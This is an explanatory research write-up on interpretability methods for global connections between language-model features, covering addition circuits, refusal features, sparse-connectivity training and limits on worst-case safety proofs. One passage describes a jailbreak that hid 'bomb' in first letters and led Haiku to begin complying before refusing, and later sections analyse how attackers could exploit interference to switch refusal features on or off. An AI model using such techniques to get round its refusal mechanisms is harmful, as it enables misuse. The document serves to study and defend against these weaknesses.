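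For 36+59, Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the answer by separate routes. In the first route, a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds the lookup feature "_6 + _9" (the underscore stands for any digit), which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. In the second, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a lookup feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The two routes together activate a feature for sums ending in 95. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

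That description comes from an attribution graph for one prompt, and the global weights extend it to other sums. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from "7 + 8" lookup features as well as "6 + 9" ones. Ameisen and colleagues report that most links in the restricted graph make sense given the operand plots of the features they connect, though they give no count. An earlier study of neurons by Nikankin and colleagues described addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics", and the virtual weights add the connections between those heuristics.

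### Why addition needs a lookup step

The reason that no feature can detect a sum of 5 in one step applies to any sum. Write the feature's input as $h(a,b) = f(a) + g(b) + c$, where $f(a)$ and $g(b)$ are the contributions of the two numbers and $c$ is a constant. For any numbers $a$, $a'$, $b$ and $b'$,

$$h(a,b) + h(a',b') = h(a,b') + h(a',b).$$

If both terms on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one term on the right must be too. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It rules out a one-step feature that fires on every pair with a given sum and on no others. The constraint holds if the attention patterns and the normalisation divisor do not change with the numbers.

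A lookup feature avoids the problem by responding to one combination. Suppose it receives an input of 1 when the first number ends in 6 and another 1 when the second ends in 9, and its threshold is 1.5. It fires only when both are true. A feature for sums ending in 5 can add the outputs of the lookup features for 0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 6+9 and 7+8, and fire when any of them is active.

The real "_6 + _9" feature responds to the two endings in either order, which requires an intermediate step. If it took input directly from the numbers and fired on both 36+59 and 59+36, it would also have to fire on 36+36 or 59+59. In the attribution graph, lookup features do take input from add-function features as well as from the original numbers.

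The researchers tested the separate routes by suppressing groups of features in Haiku on the 36+59 prompt. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route shut down while the size route stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact numbers. The experiments support separate routes on this sum, but they do not test the global weights on the other 9,999 sums.

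### What the narrow domain removes

Restricting the set of features reduces interference because there are fewer unrelated pairs. In a residual stream as wide as the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2's, about 340 out of a million unrelated sources would have a weight of at least 0.07 into a given target by chance, compared with about one out of 2,931. Features active on the same kind of prompt are also more likely to be active together, so the weights between them are more likely to matter.

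Some interference can remain, however. The "_6 + _8" lookup feature and the feature for sums ending in 5 should never fire on the same prompt, but both are active often enough to be in the graph, so the restriction would not remove a useless positive weight between them.

The addition graph may be readable more because of its operand plots than because it has less interference. Operand plots show everything a feature does on these prompts, whereas researchers usually have to guess a feature's meaning from examples of text. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the addition features from text examples alone, they made many mistakes. For example, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5, because a 5 often came next. They expect the problem to be worse for something like refusals, where there may be dozens of similar features and no operand plots to check them against.

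The fixed template probably helps with attention too. Attention heads carry information about the two numbers to the equals sign, and virtual weights leave these heads out, but the numbers' positions hardly change from prompt to prompt. Most of the later steps happen at the equals sign, where virtual weights do apply. A task where the relevant word could be anywhere in a long document would not have this advantage. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the improvement came from less interference, better labels or the simple template.

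### What the narrow domain leaves out

The addition features also respond to text that doesn't look like addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Haiku's "_6 + _9" feature fires in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. The feature also fires in academic citations. In one, Haiku has to complete the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last digit comes from adding 9 and 6.

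On this citation, five kinds of feature from the simple arithmetic graphs work together with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. The journal features are presumably inactive on the "calc:" prompts, so the addition graph would not include them. That graph shows how the model adds two numbers, but not how it works out that a citation calls for addition or which numbers to use.

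Still, the example is good evidence that some links between features hold across contexts. After the "1" of "1995", Haiku gave the correct continuation, "995", a probability of 98.6%. When the researchers suppressed the lookup feature, "997" became the most likely continuation, at 54.8%. When they replaced it with a "_9 + _9" feature, "998" became the most likely, at 66.6%. Suppression had only a weak direct effect on the output, so most of the change came through sum features and other later features. The links from lookup features to sum features therefore appear to work the same way here as in plain sums, although the researchers tested this on only one citation.

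The same weights also have to contribute to a different answer when a sum is only an intermediate step. Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and a "4 + 5" lookup feature takes part in the calculation. The weights from that feature are the same as for the prompt "4+5=", where the answer is 9. Explaining the difference requires features or attention patterns that plain addition prompts would not reveal.

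### Inputs to features for harmful requests

Lindsey and colleagues used TWERA to decide which links to follow when studying refusals. They started from a feature that responds to harmful requests in general and looked at the features upstream of it. Many of these represented particular harms, such as backdoors in computer hacking. They were active mostly on text like that used in pretraining and were not specific to conversations between a human and an assistant. The general features usually responded to a human asking the assistant for something harmful or inappropriate. The downstream links led to refusal features in later layers.

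As a check, the researchers built attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts from Sorry Bench, a dataset for testing refusals, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and the global weights linked them strongly to each other. The features' decoder vectors fell into several loose groups with different meanings. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that refusal is more complicated than a single direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

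The check is not fully independent, because features that are influential on the same prompts will often be active at the same tokens, and TWERA is higher for features that are often active together. Some of the strength of the links among them therefore comes from how the score is defined. The upstream list has the same weakness as the re-ranked game feature, and needs the same comparison with a list based on co-activation alone.

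Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general features for harmful requests. They point out that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. But a dictionary trained on few refusals would be unlikely to learn features for them, even if the model had them. Comparing the links in the same model before and after fine-tuning would give better evidence.

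The interventions in this part of the study tested an attribution graph for a single prompt. Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing them produces a toxic gas, but it will write one for either product alone. The researchers built the graph for the refusal, switched off its key groups of features, and recorded the model's answers. They report no interventions on the links they found by following the global weights.

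One of their jailbreak examples shows why a list of inputs is not enough to predict a refusal. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply before refusing. On the word "bomb", the two most plausible features for harmful requests or refusals reached only about 30% and 10% of their highest activation on a direct request for bomb-making instructions. When the researchers strongly activated a more specific feature, for making a bomb, the harmful-request features became active and Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating general bomb features never raised the chance of an immediate refusal above 6%. Both kinds of feature might appear in a list of things related to harmful requests, but only the specific kind could trigger an immediate refusal here, and only when the researchers let the attention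 patterns change. The global weights do not describe those patterns.

### Why most global connections remain hard to read

Apart from these successes, Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections between features hard to understand. They attribute this to interference, which makes the graph too crowded, and to the influence carried by attention heads, which the graph leaves out. A better filter for interference would therefore solve only part of the problem.

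The published examples do not show how common readable connections are. The researchers chose addition because it is simple and well structured, and the "Say a game name" feature to illustrate interference. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as successes and a biased sample. Even from attribution graphs for individual prompts, which include attention routes, they got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they give no such figure for global weights. A fairer estimate would come from choosing features at random, mixing their real connections with shuffled ones, and asking people to judge the connections without knowing which are real.

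Feature splitting is another difficulty because it can spread the connections of a single concept over many nodes, each active in slightly different contexts. The twelve "during" prompts, for example, share no active feature. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. For individual prompts, Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand. They also tried grouping features automatically, by the similarity of their decoder vectors or by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. Grouping by hand is slow even for one prompt, and would be impractical for a graph of millions of features.

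Larger dictionaries reconstruct more of the model's computation, but in a global graph they may split one connection, which a person would describe in a single sentence, into hundreds of smaller ones. This is less of a problem in the addition graph because its features are naturally arranged by digit and size, which makes related features easy to recognise.

### Combining graphs from many inputs

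Several later studies with transcoders still build a separate graph for each input. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) builds one for each language-model prompt, keeps the 4,096 features with the most downstream influence, and then prunes the graph to retain 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) builds one graph per image, averages activations over the parts of the image, and keeps only positive links, so its graphs cannot show one feature suppressing another.

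Researchers can also compare graphs for many prompts and look for features that recur. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) compares circuits for questions whose answers depend on the date, to separate features that matter for particular years from those involved in recalling dated facts generally. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* compared Haiku's graphs for three simple prompts in English, French and Chinese. The key features shared by all three languages made up 0.8–2.6% of the nodes in each graph, but 10–58% of the paths ran through them. This is evidence of a shared mechanism, and the graphs include the attention routes that fixed weights leave out. However, the comparison cannot reveal a route that none of its prompts uses.

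CircuitLens, a method by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, groups a feature's activations by the earlier features and attention heads that contribute to them. It first drops contributors that appear in too few examples. It then measures how similar two examples are by dividing the number of contributors they share by the number that appear in either. If one example has contributors A, B and C and another has B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Finally, a clustering algorithm that doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance groups similar examples.

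A single average such as TWERA would combine these groups. If a feature is active on two kinds of text, each with its own set of sources, a list ranked by TWERA would include both sets without indicating that they never act together. However, the groups describe one feature at a time, and joining them into a graph of the whole model would again require following many combinations of features.

Some work uses the fixed weights in other kinds of model. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies transcoders to a model of biological cells, and separates general connections from their importance on a particular input. It misleadingly describes transcoder features themselves as input-invariant. Only the weights between the features are fixed, and their activations depend on the input as those of SAE features do. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*,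 a study of vision transformers, comes closer to a dataset-wide graph because its links account for co-activation.

### Hubs and other graph statistics

With a complete graph, a researcher could look for hubs, which are features with unusually many strong links, or for groups of densely connected features. Ameisen and colleagues publish the addition graph for browsing but do not report statistics on hubs or groups. These statistics would need careful interpretation, because the choice of weight can make a feature a hub.

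Raw virtual weights depend on the units of feature activation, so rescaling one feature can give it far more links above a given cutoff. Normalising the features fixes this, but a direction shared by the decoder vectors can still inflate the weights. Suppose every decoder vector has length 1 and a component of 0.1 in some shared direction, and a target's encoder vector has a component of 0.8 in that direction. The shared component then adds 0.08 to every source's weight into the target, about four times the typical chance weight in Gemma's residual stream. The target would look like a hub even if the shared component contributed only a nearly constant amount to its input. Subtracting the average decoder vector from each source's decoder vector before calculating the weights would remove this effect.

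TWERA can create hubs among the sources instead, because a feature that is always active, like source C in the ten-token example, can get high scores for many targets. The addition features that are active on most of the 10,000 prompts would probably be hubs of this kind. They might carry useful information, such as whether the prompt is a calculation, or they might act as little more than a constant bias. Counting links cannot distinguish these cases, so a researcher would need to suppress each feature across many prompts and see which later features change.

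## Training for fewer connections between features

A filter applied after training can remove only the weights that the model doesn't need. In the tiny language model of Turner and colleagues, the best filter had to keep about 99 million of 331 million weights to limit the rise in loss to about 0.01 nats. But the training of that model and its transcoder didn't reward having few connections. Researchers have tried adding such a reward at different points.

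| Method | What training changes | What becomes sparse | Same connections on every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsely connected CLTs | The transcoder | Virtual weights between features | Yes |
| Jacobian SAEs | The dictionaries around one MLP | Derivatives between active features | No |
| Weight-sparse transformers | The language model itself | The model's own parameters | Yes |
| Parameter decomposition | The unit of description | The pieces of the weights needed on each input | The pieces are fixed, but different inputs need different ones |

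### A switch on every virtual weight

In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori attaches an on-off switch to each virtual weight and learns which weights to turn off. Every layer has two dictionaries, a CLT that reads the MLP's input and an SAE on the attention output. Because of the SAEs, the influence that attention carries between tokens also passes through features. The basic global weights leave this influence out.

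The method has four steps:

1. Write each feature's input as a sum over earlier features. For an earlier dictionary $u$ and a later one $d$, the virtual weights form a matrix $V_{ud}$. For an attention SAE there is one such matrix per head, which also includes the head's output-value matrix. Drori freezes the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values in the original model, which makes attention linear, so the sum holds apart from reconstruction errors.
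2. Give each matrix a mask $M_{ud}$ of the same shape, with entries of 0 or 1. Each entry depends on a trainable number and is 1 when that number is positive. A hard switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.
3. Run a forward pass that uses only the connections left on: $$\tilde F_d = \sigma\Big(\sum_u (M_{ud} \odot V_{ud})\,\tilde F_u\Big)$$ Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\sigma$ is the dictionary's activation function. Each layer uses the activations that this pass has just computed for earlier layers, without any error terms from the original model.
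4. Penalise the number of switches that are on, and train the dictionaries and masks together.

For example, suppose three sources have activations of 3, 2 and 1, and weights of 2, 0.5 and −1.5 into one target. The full sum is 5.5. If the mask drops the second connection, the sum is 4.5, and the second source can no longer affect the target directly on any input. Training keeps the connection only if dropping it would increase the error by more than the penalty for keeping it.

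The masks address two causes of interference. The penalty encourages training to turn off weights between features that are never active together, and the masks allow each weight to be turned off without changing the others. The method should also keep connections that completely suppress a feature, even though ERA and TWERA score these connections as zero. Turning one off would activate the target feature where it should be inactive, which would make the reconstruction worse.

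Each training step also runs the dictionaries in the ordinary way on the original model's activations. The loss includes reconstruction terms for both passes and a term that keeps the sparse pass close to the ordinary one. According to Drori, without the ordinary pass, errors in the early layers would corrupt the training signal for later ones, and the sparse pass might reproduce the activations by a different mechanism from the original model's.

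Two parts of the computation stay dense. Every feature still receives the whole token embedding, so the masks don't simplify a de-embedding. The masked weights also don't explain the attention patterns.

### Results on a six-layer model

Drori trained the masked dictionaries on Pythia-70M with 200 million tokens and six strengths of mask penalty. Reconstruction improved as the number of connections rose, but it remained poor even with every switch on, because the sparse pass leaves out the reconstruction errors at each layer and these inaccuracies compound. Many features also stopped firing during training. Sparse connectivity was probably not the main cause, since the same thing happened in ordinary dictionaries trained for comparison, although even more features were dead in the sparse pass.

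The published circuits come from a run with a median of about 100 connections per working feature. Drori took the first three working features from each of four dictionaries, which avoids picking only the good examples. One feature responds to passages about the education of notable people. Its strongest sources are similar features, which receive input from features for words such as "university" and "faculty". Another responds to news about companies or countries, and its sources respond to business words, country names and news outlets. Other connections make less sense. For example, a feature for tokens after words like "digital" and "visual" connects strongly to one for tokens that follow a "y".

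A feature for capitalised words after "of" shows why it can be hard to get down to a small number of connections. It has 169 upstream connections, and most of them come from features that seem to respond to "of" in different contexts. A person would describe these as one connection. The mask can't merge features that training has split, because it only deletes the links between them.

Drori doubts that these circuits give much more insight than sorting the virtual weights of standard dictionaries by size, but did not compare the two. The examples show that masked connections can be readable, but without that comparison we can't tell whether masking made them readable. Drori expects obvious gains only for features with fewer than about 20 connections.

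Commenters on the post raised the amount of compute needed more than any objection in principle. One had planned to penalise the gradients between features instead, hoping that this would also discourage features that are sparse but complicate later computation, and gave up partly because the penalty would take too much compute. Drori replied that masks make the forward pass exactly sparse, so no one has to choose a cutoff for which connections count.

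Memory is also a problem for masks. Drori suggests using co-occurrence statistics to choose about 1,000 candidate connections per feature, and training switches only for those. That would save a lot of memory, but it could bring back the problem with inhibition, since a feature never co-occurs with another feature that completely suppresses it.

### Penalising derivatives instead of weights

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, had already trained for sparse connections across a single MLP. They train one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output. Let $x_j$ be the activation of an input feature and $y_i$ that of an output feature. The derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial y_i / \partial x_j$ form a matrix called the Jacobian, and the loss adds their absolute values to the two reconstruction errors:

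$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \|y - \hat y\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

In the first two terms, $x$ and $y$ stand for the MLP's full input and output vectors, and $k$ is the number of features active on each side. With 32,000 features per side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, but with $k = 32$ only 1,024 link an active input feature to an active output feature. The researchers computed only these entries, so training a pair of SAEs took about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

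In Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives, while reconstruction became only slightly worse and interpretability scores stayed similar. The derivatives were also sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that the method detects some structure the model learned.

These derivatives can differ from one text to another, so they are not global weights. Farnik and colleagues found that for 97.7% of pairs of active features, the derivative accurately predicted the effect of lowering the input feature's activation by 1. This shows that the relation is nearly linear while the rest of the input stays fixed, but the slope can depend on the rest of the input, just as $xy$ is linear in $x$ with slope $y$. So a feature may depend on a few sources on each token but on many across a dataset. Drori's masks are stricter because they fix one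 set of sources for all inputs.

### Changing the model itself

A more drastic option is to train a language model that has few connections to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. After every optimisation step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 is non-zero.

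This also makes most virtual weights between neurons exactly zero. Suppose each neuron writes to 4 of 2,000 residual stream dimensions and each later neuron reads from 4, all chosen at random. Then only about 0.8% of pairs share a dimension, and the rest have a virtual weight of zero. The units are the model's own neurons and channels, so there is no transcoder error.

Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest part of each model that could do each of 20 simple coding tasks. They removed units by fixing them at their average activation. On average, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar pretraining loss. One circuit determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quote. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another distinguishes the two types. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the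 opening quote and copies the second neuron's output.

The total number of connections these units have matters more for reading global weights. The main parts of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could understand this circuit without data from the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets. Its six channels have 283 connections, and other units that they left out of the description add 1,217.

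Researchers used the bracket circuit to predict mistakes on new inputs. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal, and unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should inflate it. Both kinds of input caused mistakes in the full sparse model, and long lists also caused them in dense models of similar ability.

Gao's LessWrong announcement of the work (2025) describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". Each circuit covers a whole task, but not every input on which its units matter. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single MLP weights on text from the full training distribution. They removed a weight and had a language model write short rules for where the removal changed the predictions. To test each rule, they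 restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. If the rule is good, the first restoration recovers most of the lost performance and the second recovers little.

On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed this test. The figure was 9.6% for a sparse model that Drori trained on simple stories, 1.5% for its dense counterpart and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. Sparse training helps, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no simple rule. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

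Training the largest models this way would take too much compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of comparable ability. They therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to produce a single quote after a double-quoted string. A second test had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

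### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit that performs well may not be the one the model uses. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three language tasks. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense model, as Gao and colleagues had found, and the circuits looked interpretable. But several checks suggested that the circuits may not reflect how the models do the tasks.

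- **A nonsense task.** Drori asked for "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, in place of "he" and "she". A circuit of about 30 units did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 units for a similar loss on the real task.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, a head attends strongly to the name when choosing a pronoun. In the extracted circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and gets the right answer by using only units that respond to names.
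- **Changed roles.** One unit was active on male names in the full model, but after pruning it was negative on female names instead. A unit that identified questions in a pruned circuit did not do so in the full model.
- **Different generalisation.** In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. Drori extracted circuits using only pairs of opposite gender, where a circuit can also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender pairs. Of the 77 extraction runs that reached the target loss, many gave circuits that were almost always wrong on those pairs.

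These results are evidence against the extraction method, but Drori says they don't show whether weight-sparse training is promising. Drori set removed units to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, but later suspected that averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues had written that their test is not a perfect measure of faithfulness and that stricter tests are needed.

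A commenter who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems in that field. With enough units to choose from, a search can get the right answer by removing units whose effects cancel in just the way needed. The commenter proposed removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the supposedly irrelevant units instead of always removing all of them.

Drori's masked transcoders have a milder version of this risk, because training selects their connections too. They have to reproduce activations at every layer on general text, which allows fewer shortcuts than a single narrow task does. Nobody appears to have run the same checks on them.

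### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition keeps the original model and looks for a unit other than the transcoder feature. The first attribution-based version was very expensive because each component could span every matrix in the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

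Each piece reads from its input along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, much as a transcoder feature uses its encoder and decoder vectors. Training is designed to make as few pieces as possible necessary on each input. It involves removing random amounts of the other pieces and checking that the output stays the same.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also choose the removals adversarially, to do as much damage as possible. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both may change nothing, but removing only one does damage, so the method counts both as necessary. The commenter on Drori's post recommends this safeguard.

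They decomposed a four-layer model of 67 million parameters into about 10,000 working pieces, of which about 205 matter at each token. In a separate test, the number of working pieces stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as they increased the number available eightfold, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. Avoiding this kind of feature splitting could remove many redundant connections, such as those from the features for "of" in Drori's example.

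Using only the pieces judged necessary still raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had about that loss after 8–12% of its training. The decomposition withstood about 20 steps of adversarial search but failed badly after 160.

For global weights, the most useful gain may be in attention. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate a fixed interaction strength between each query piece $c$ and key piece $c'$ in a head:

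$$\big(\|v_c\|\,u_c\big)^{T} R_\tau \big(\|v_{c'}\|\,u_{c'}\big)$$

$R_\tau$ is the rotation that rotary position encoding applies for two tokens $\tau$ positions apart. The lengths $\|v_c\|$ and $\|v_{c'}\|$ remove the dependence on arbitrary units, and only the sign of each piece's typical activation comes from data. The second layer has 15 working query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs to inspect for each head and distance. The SAE dictionary that Ge and colleagues used gives about 604 million pairs per head. One pair in the decomposed model interacts most strongly at short distances in several heads, as expected of a mechanism for attending to recent tokens.

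It is unclear how well this will work in larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) report that the adversarial method's pieces were no more recognisable than chance when they applied it to one MLP matrix of Gemma 2. Their own method, which ties each piece to a sparse feature of the model's activations, did much better. It also worked on a matrix in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, but they evaluated only one matrix per model, not a whole network.

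To connect pieces into circuits, Cao and colleagues score each pair by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_2\,e_1\big]\,(u_1 \cdot v_2),$$

where $e_1$ is the first piece's activation and $g_2$ is 1 when the second is active and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as ERA and the same weaknesses: it depends on the chosen text and misses complete suppression. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their kind of decomposition.

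## Whether fixed weights could support safety claims about all inputs

Testing a language model covers only the prompts that someone tries. With a complete list of what can activate a feature, researchers could also make claims about prompts that nobody has tried. For example, if they showed that no input activates a refusal feature without a harmful request, they would know that the model never refuses a harmless request because of that feature.

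### The enumeration argument

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) suggests that listing all of a model's features would be a significant step toward showing that certain circuits do not exist. The goal is to be confident that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. The paper compares this to a universal quantifier, the "for all" of formal logic. There are far too many possible prompts to check, but researchers might be able to go through a list of the model's features. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

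Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives "a model will never lie" as an example of the kind of claim safety requires. This claim is about the worst case, including inputs unlike the training data, whereas machine learning researchers usually measure averages over a distribution of inputs. Olah thinks a complete set of features might make such claims possible if researchers can solve superposition and scale their methods to large models. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

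Safety claims would need to cover the connections between features as well as the features themselves. In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues write that "this model has no feature for deceptive behaviour" isn't quite the right claim, because a model that represents the world will probably need to represent bad behaviour too. A better claim would be that features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits. Even this is hard to state precisely, because superposition gives nearly every pair of features a non-zero virtual weight, and someone has to decide how weak a connection must be to count as no connection.

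Studying a narrow domain doesn't solve the problem either. In the toy models, features that often occurred together had nearly orthogonal directions, so they interfered little within each group. This suggests that a restricted graph, like the one for addition, can be accurate within its domain. But Elhage and colleagues point out that safety claims need explanations that hold for all inputs, including those outside the training distribution.

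### What a proof would need

Let $H$ be the set of earlier features that represent harmful requests, and let $\theta_t$ be the target's threshold. Ignoring normalisation, and counting token embeddings among the sources, a proof would have to show that

$$b_t + \sum_{s \notin H} a_s V_{st} + \text{attention} + \text{error} \;\le\; \theta_t$$

on every input where all the features in $H$ are inactive. The reverse claim, that every harmful request activates the target, matters more for preventing misuse. It needs a lower limit on the target's input instead of an upper one.

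The error term contains everything in the original model that the transcoders miss, so including it makes the sum exact. But the proof then needs a limit on the error for all inputs, and nobody has one. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function from the model's, and could then be very inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs.

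Even a modest error could be enough to activate the target. Suppose 100 features are active at 1 and have decoder vectors of length 1 in random directions. Their sum has a length of about 10, so an error 11.5% as long, roughly the average rate for the largest CLT of the 18-layer model, has a length of 1.15. In a stream of 2,304 dimensions, an error in a random direction would typically change the target's input by only 0.02, but one along the target's encoder vector would add the full 1.15. Errors are also likely to be larger on the strange prompts that attackers write, such as the obfuscated malware request, where error nodes dominated the scrambled words.

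A proof can limit a head's contribution without explaining where the head attends. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so its contribution is a weighted average of the values available from each token and can't exceed the largest of them. But this limit ignores which token the head attends to. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified this option as correct. A proof that allowed the heads to attend to any option could not show that the model picks the right one.

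The labels also have to be correct on every input. If a feature in $H$ also responds to a harmless phrase, the inequality can hold while the claim about harmful requests is false. Researchers usually label features by looking at text that activates them, so the labels depend on tested inputs, a limitation the enumeration argument was supposed to avoid. Labelling millions of features would probably require help from AI systems, and Olah raises a concern about trusting one AI system to audit another.

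Claims about first-layer features are easier to check because input tokens need no labels. Without attention and position, the input to such a feature depends only on the current token, so a researcher can try all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. There are already about 2.5 billion possible two-token sequences.

### How much interference could add

Interference would prevent a useful proof even without errors or attention, and even if every label were correct. Suppose a target has a million upstream features outside $H$, all unrelated to it. Their decoder vectors and the target's encoder vector are random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions. No activation exceeds 1, the target's bias is zero, and its threshold is about 1. The weights then average zero, with a typical size of 1/48.

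If any combination of features can be active, the worst case is that every source with a positive weight is fully active and all the others are off. About half the weights are positive, so the total is

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{1}{48}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \;\approx\; 8{,}300.$$

This limit is useless against a threshold of 1. It is also unrealistic, because no ordinary input activates half a million features at once.

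If at most 100 features can be active instead, the 100 largest weights average about 0.082, so together they could add about 8. This is a thousand times smaller than the first limit but still eight times the threshold. About 11 of these features would be enough to activate the target, so we can't prove that unrelated features won't activate it. The limit of 100 is also an assumption. CLT training discourages activity but sets no maximum on the number of active features or on how strongly they activate.

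Ordinary text would rarely reveal the problem. If the 100 active features were chosen at random, their positive and negative contributions would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.2. It would exceed 1 only about once in 1.3 million cases. The worst-case total is about 40 times the typical one, and an attacker can search for it. The length of the residual stream would not reveal the attack either, because the worst 100 features would make it only about 30% longer than 100 random ones would.

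The limit of 8 is too high if no text can activate those 100 features together. Showing that would require limiting the inputs to each feature, which also include interference from its own upstream features. A wider stream would help, but bringing the total for 100 features below 1 would take about 157,000 dimensions. With at most 10 active features, the total would be about 0.93, leaving almost no room for attention or error.

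Interference can reduce the target's input by as much as it can raise it. The reverse claim therefore has the same problem, because unrelated features could in principle keep the target off during a harmful request.

### Why filtering makes the claim less safe

Filtering out interference weights makes the list of connections readable but doesn't remove them from the model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that large virtual weights are a real part of the model's forward pass. For example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" has little effect on ordinary text because other paths keep that continuation unlikely. It could matter much more on an input that weakened those paths.

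The filter's cutoff is also based on an average. The version of the tiny model that kept 30% of its weights dropped those with an estimated average effect below about $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$ nats per token. A weight that changed the output by 1 nat on one token in ten billion would fall below that cutoff, and the 537 million tokens used for scoring would probably include no such token. The small rise in loss after pruning is also an average, so it doesn't limit how much the output can change on a particular input.

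Researchers therefore have to choose between a filtered list, which may leave out the connection an attacker uses, and the full list, which gives a limit too loose to prove anything. They could use the filtered list as the explanation and add a worst-case allowance for the removed weights, but this would bring back most of the looseness. In the worked example, every weight is interference, so the allowance would be the same 8.

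Filters based on co-activation also cause a problem for the reverse claim, because they miss connections that completely suppress a feature. A safety analysis most needs to include connections that can turn off a refusal feature.

Drori's masked transcoders don't avoid this conflict, because they remove connections only from the replacement model. Any effect those connections have in the original model becomes part of the error. The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues need more compute but are more promising here, because the weights set to zero are in the model itself.

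### Evidence from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model fail. Elhage and colleagues used a toy model that reproduces its input to study whether superposition makes such attacks easier. Without superposition, the weights into the first output are $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, so only the first concept affects it. With superposition, they are more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \ldots)$, so an attacker can also change many other concepts slightly, choosing the direction of each change so that their effects on the first output add up.

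If the attacker's total change has length $\lambda$, the first output's value before the ReLU can move by up to

$$\lambda\sqrt{1 + \textstyle\sum \epsilon^2}.$$

With 100 overlaps of size 0.1, this is about $1.4\lambda$. With a million overlaps of size 1/48, it is about $21\lambda$.

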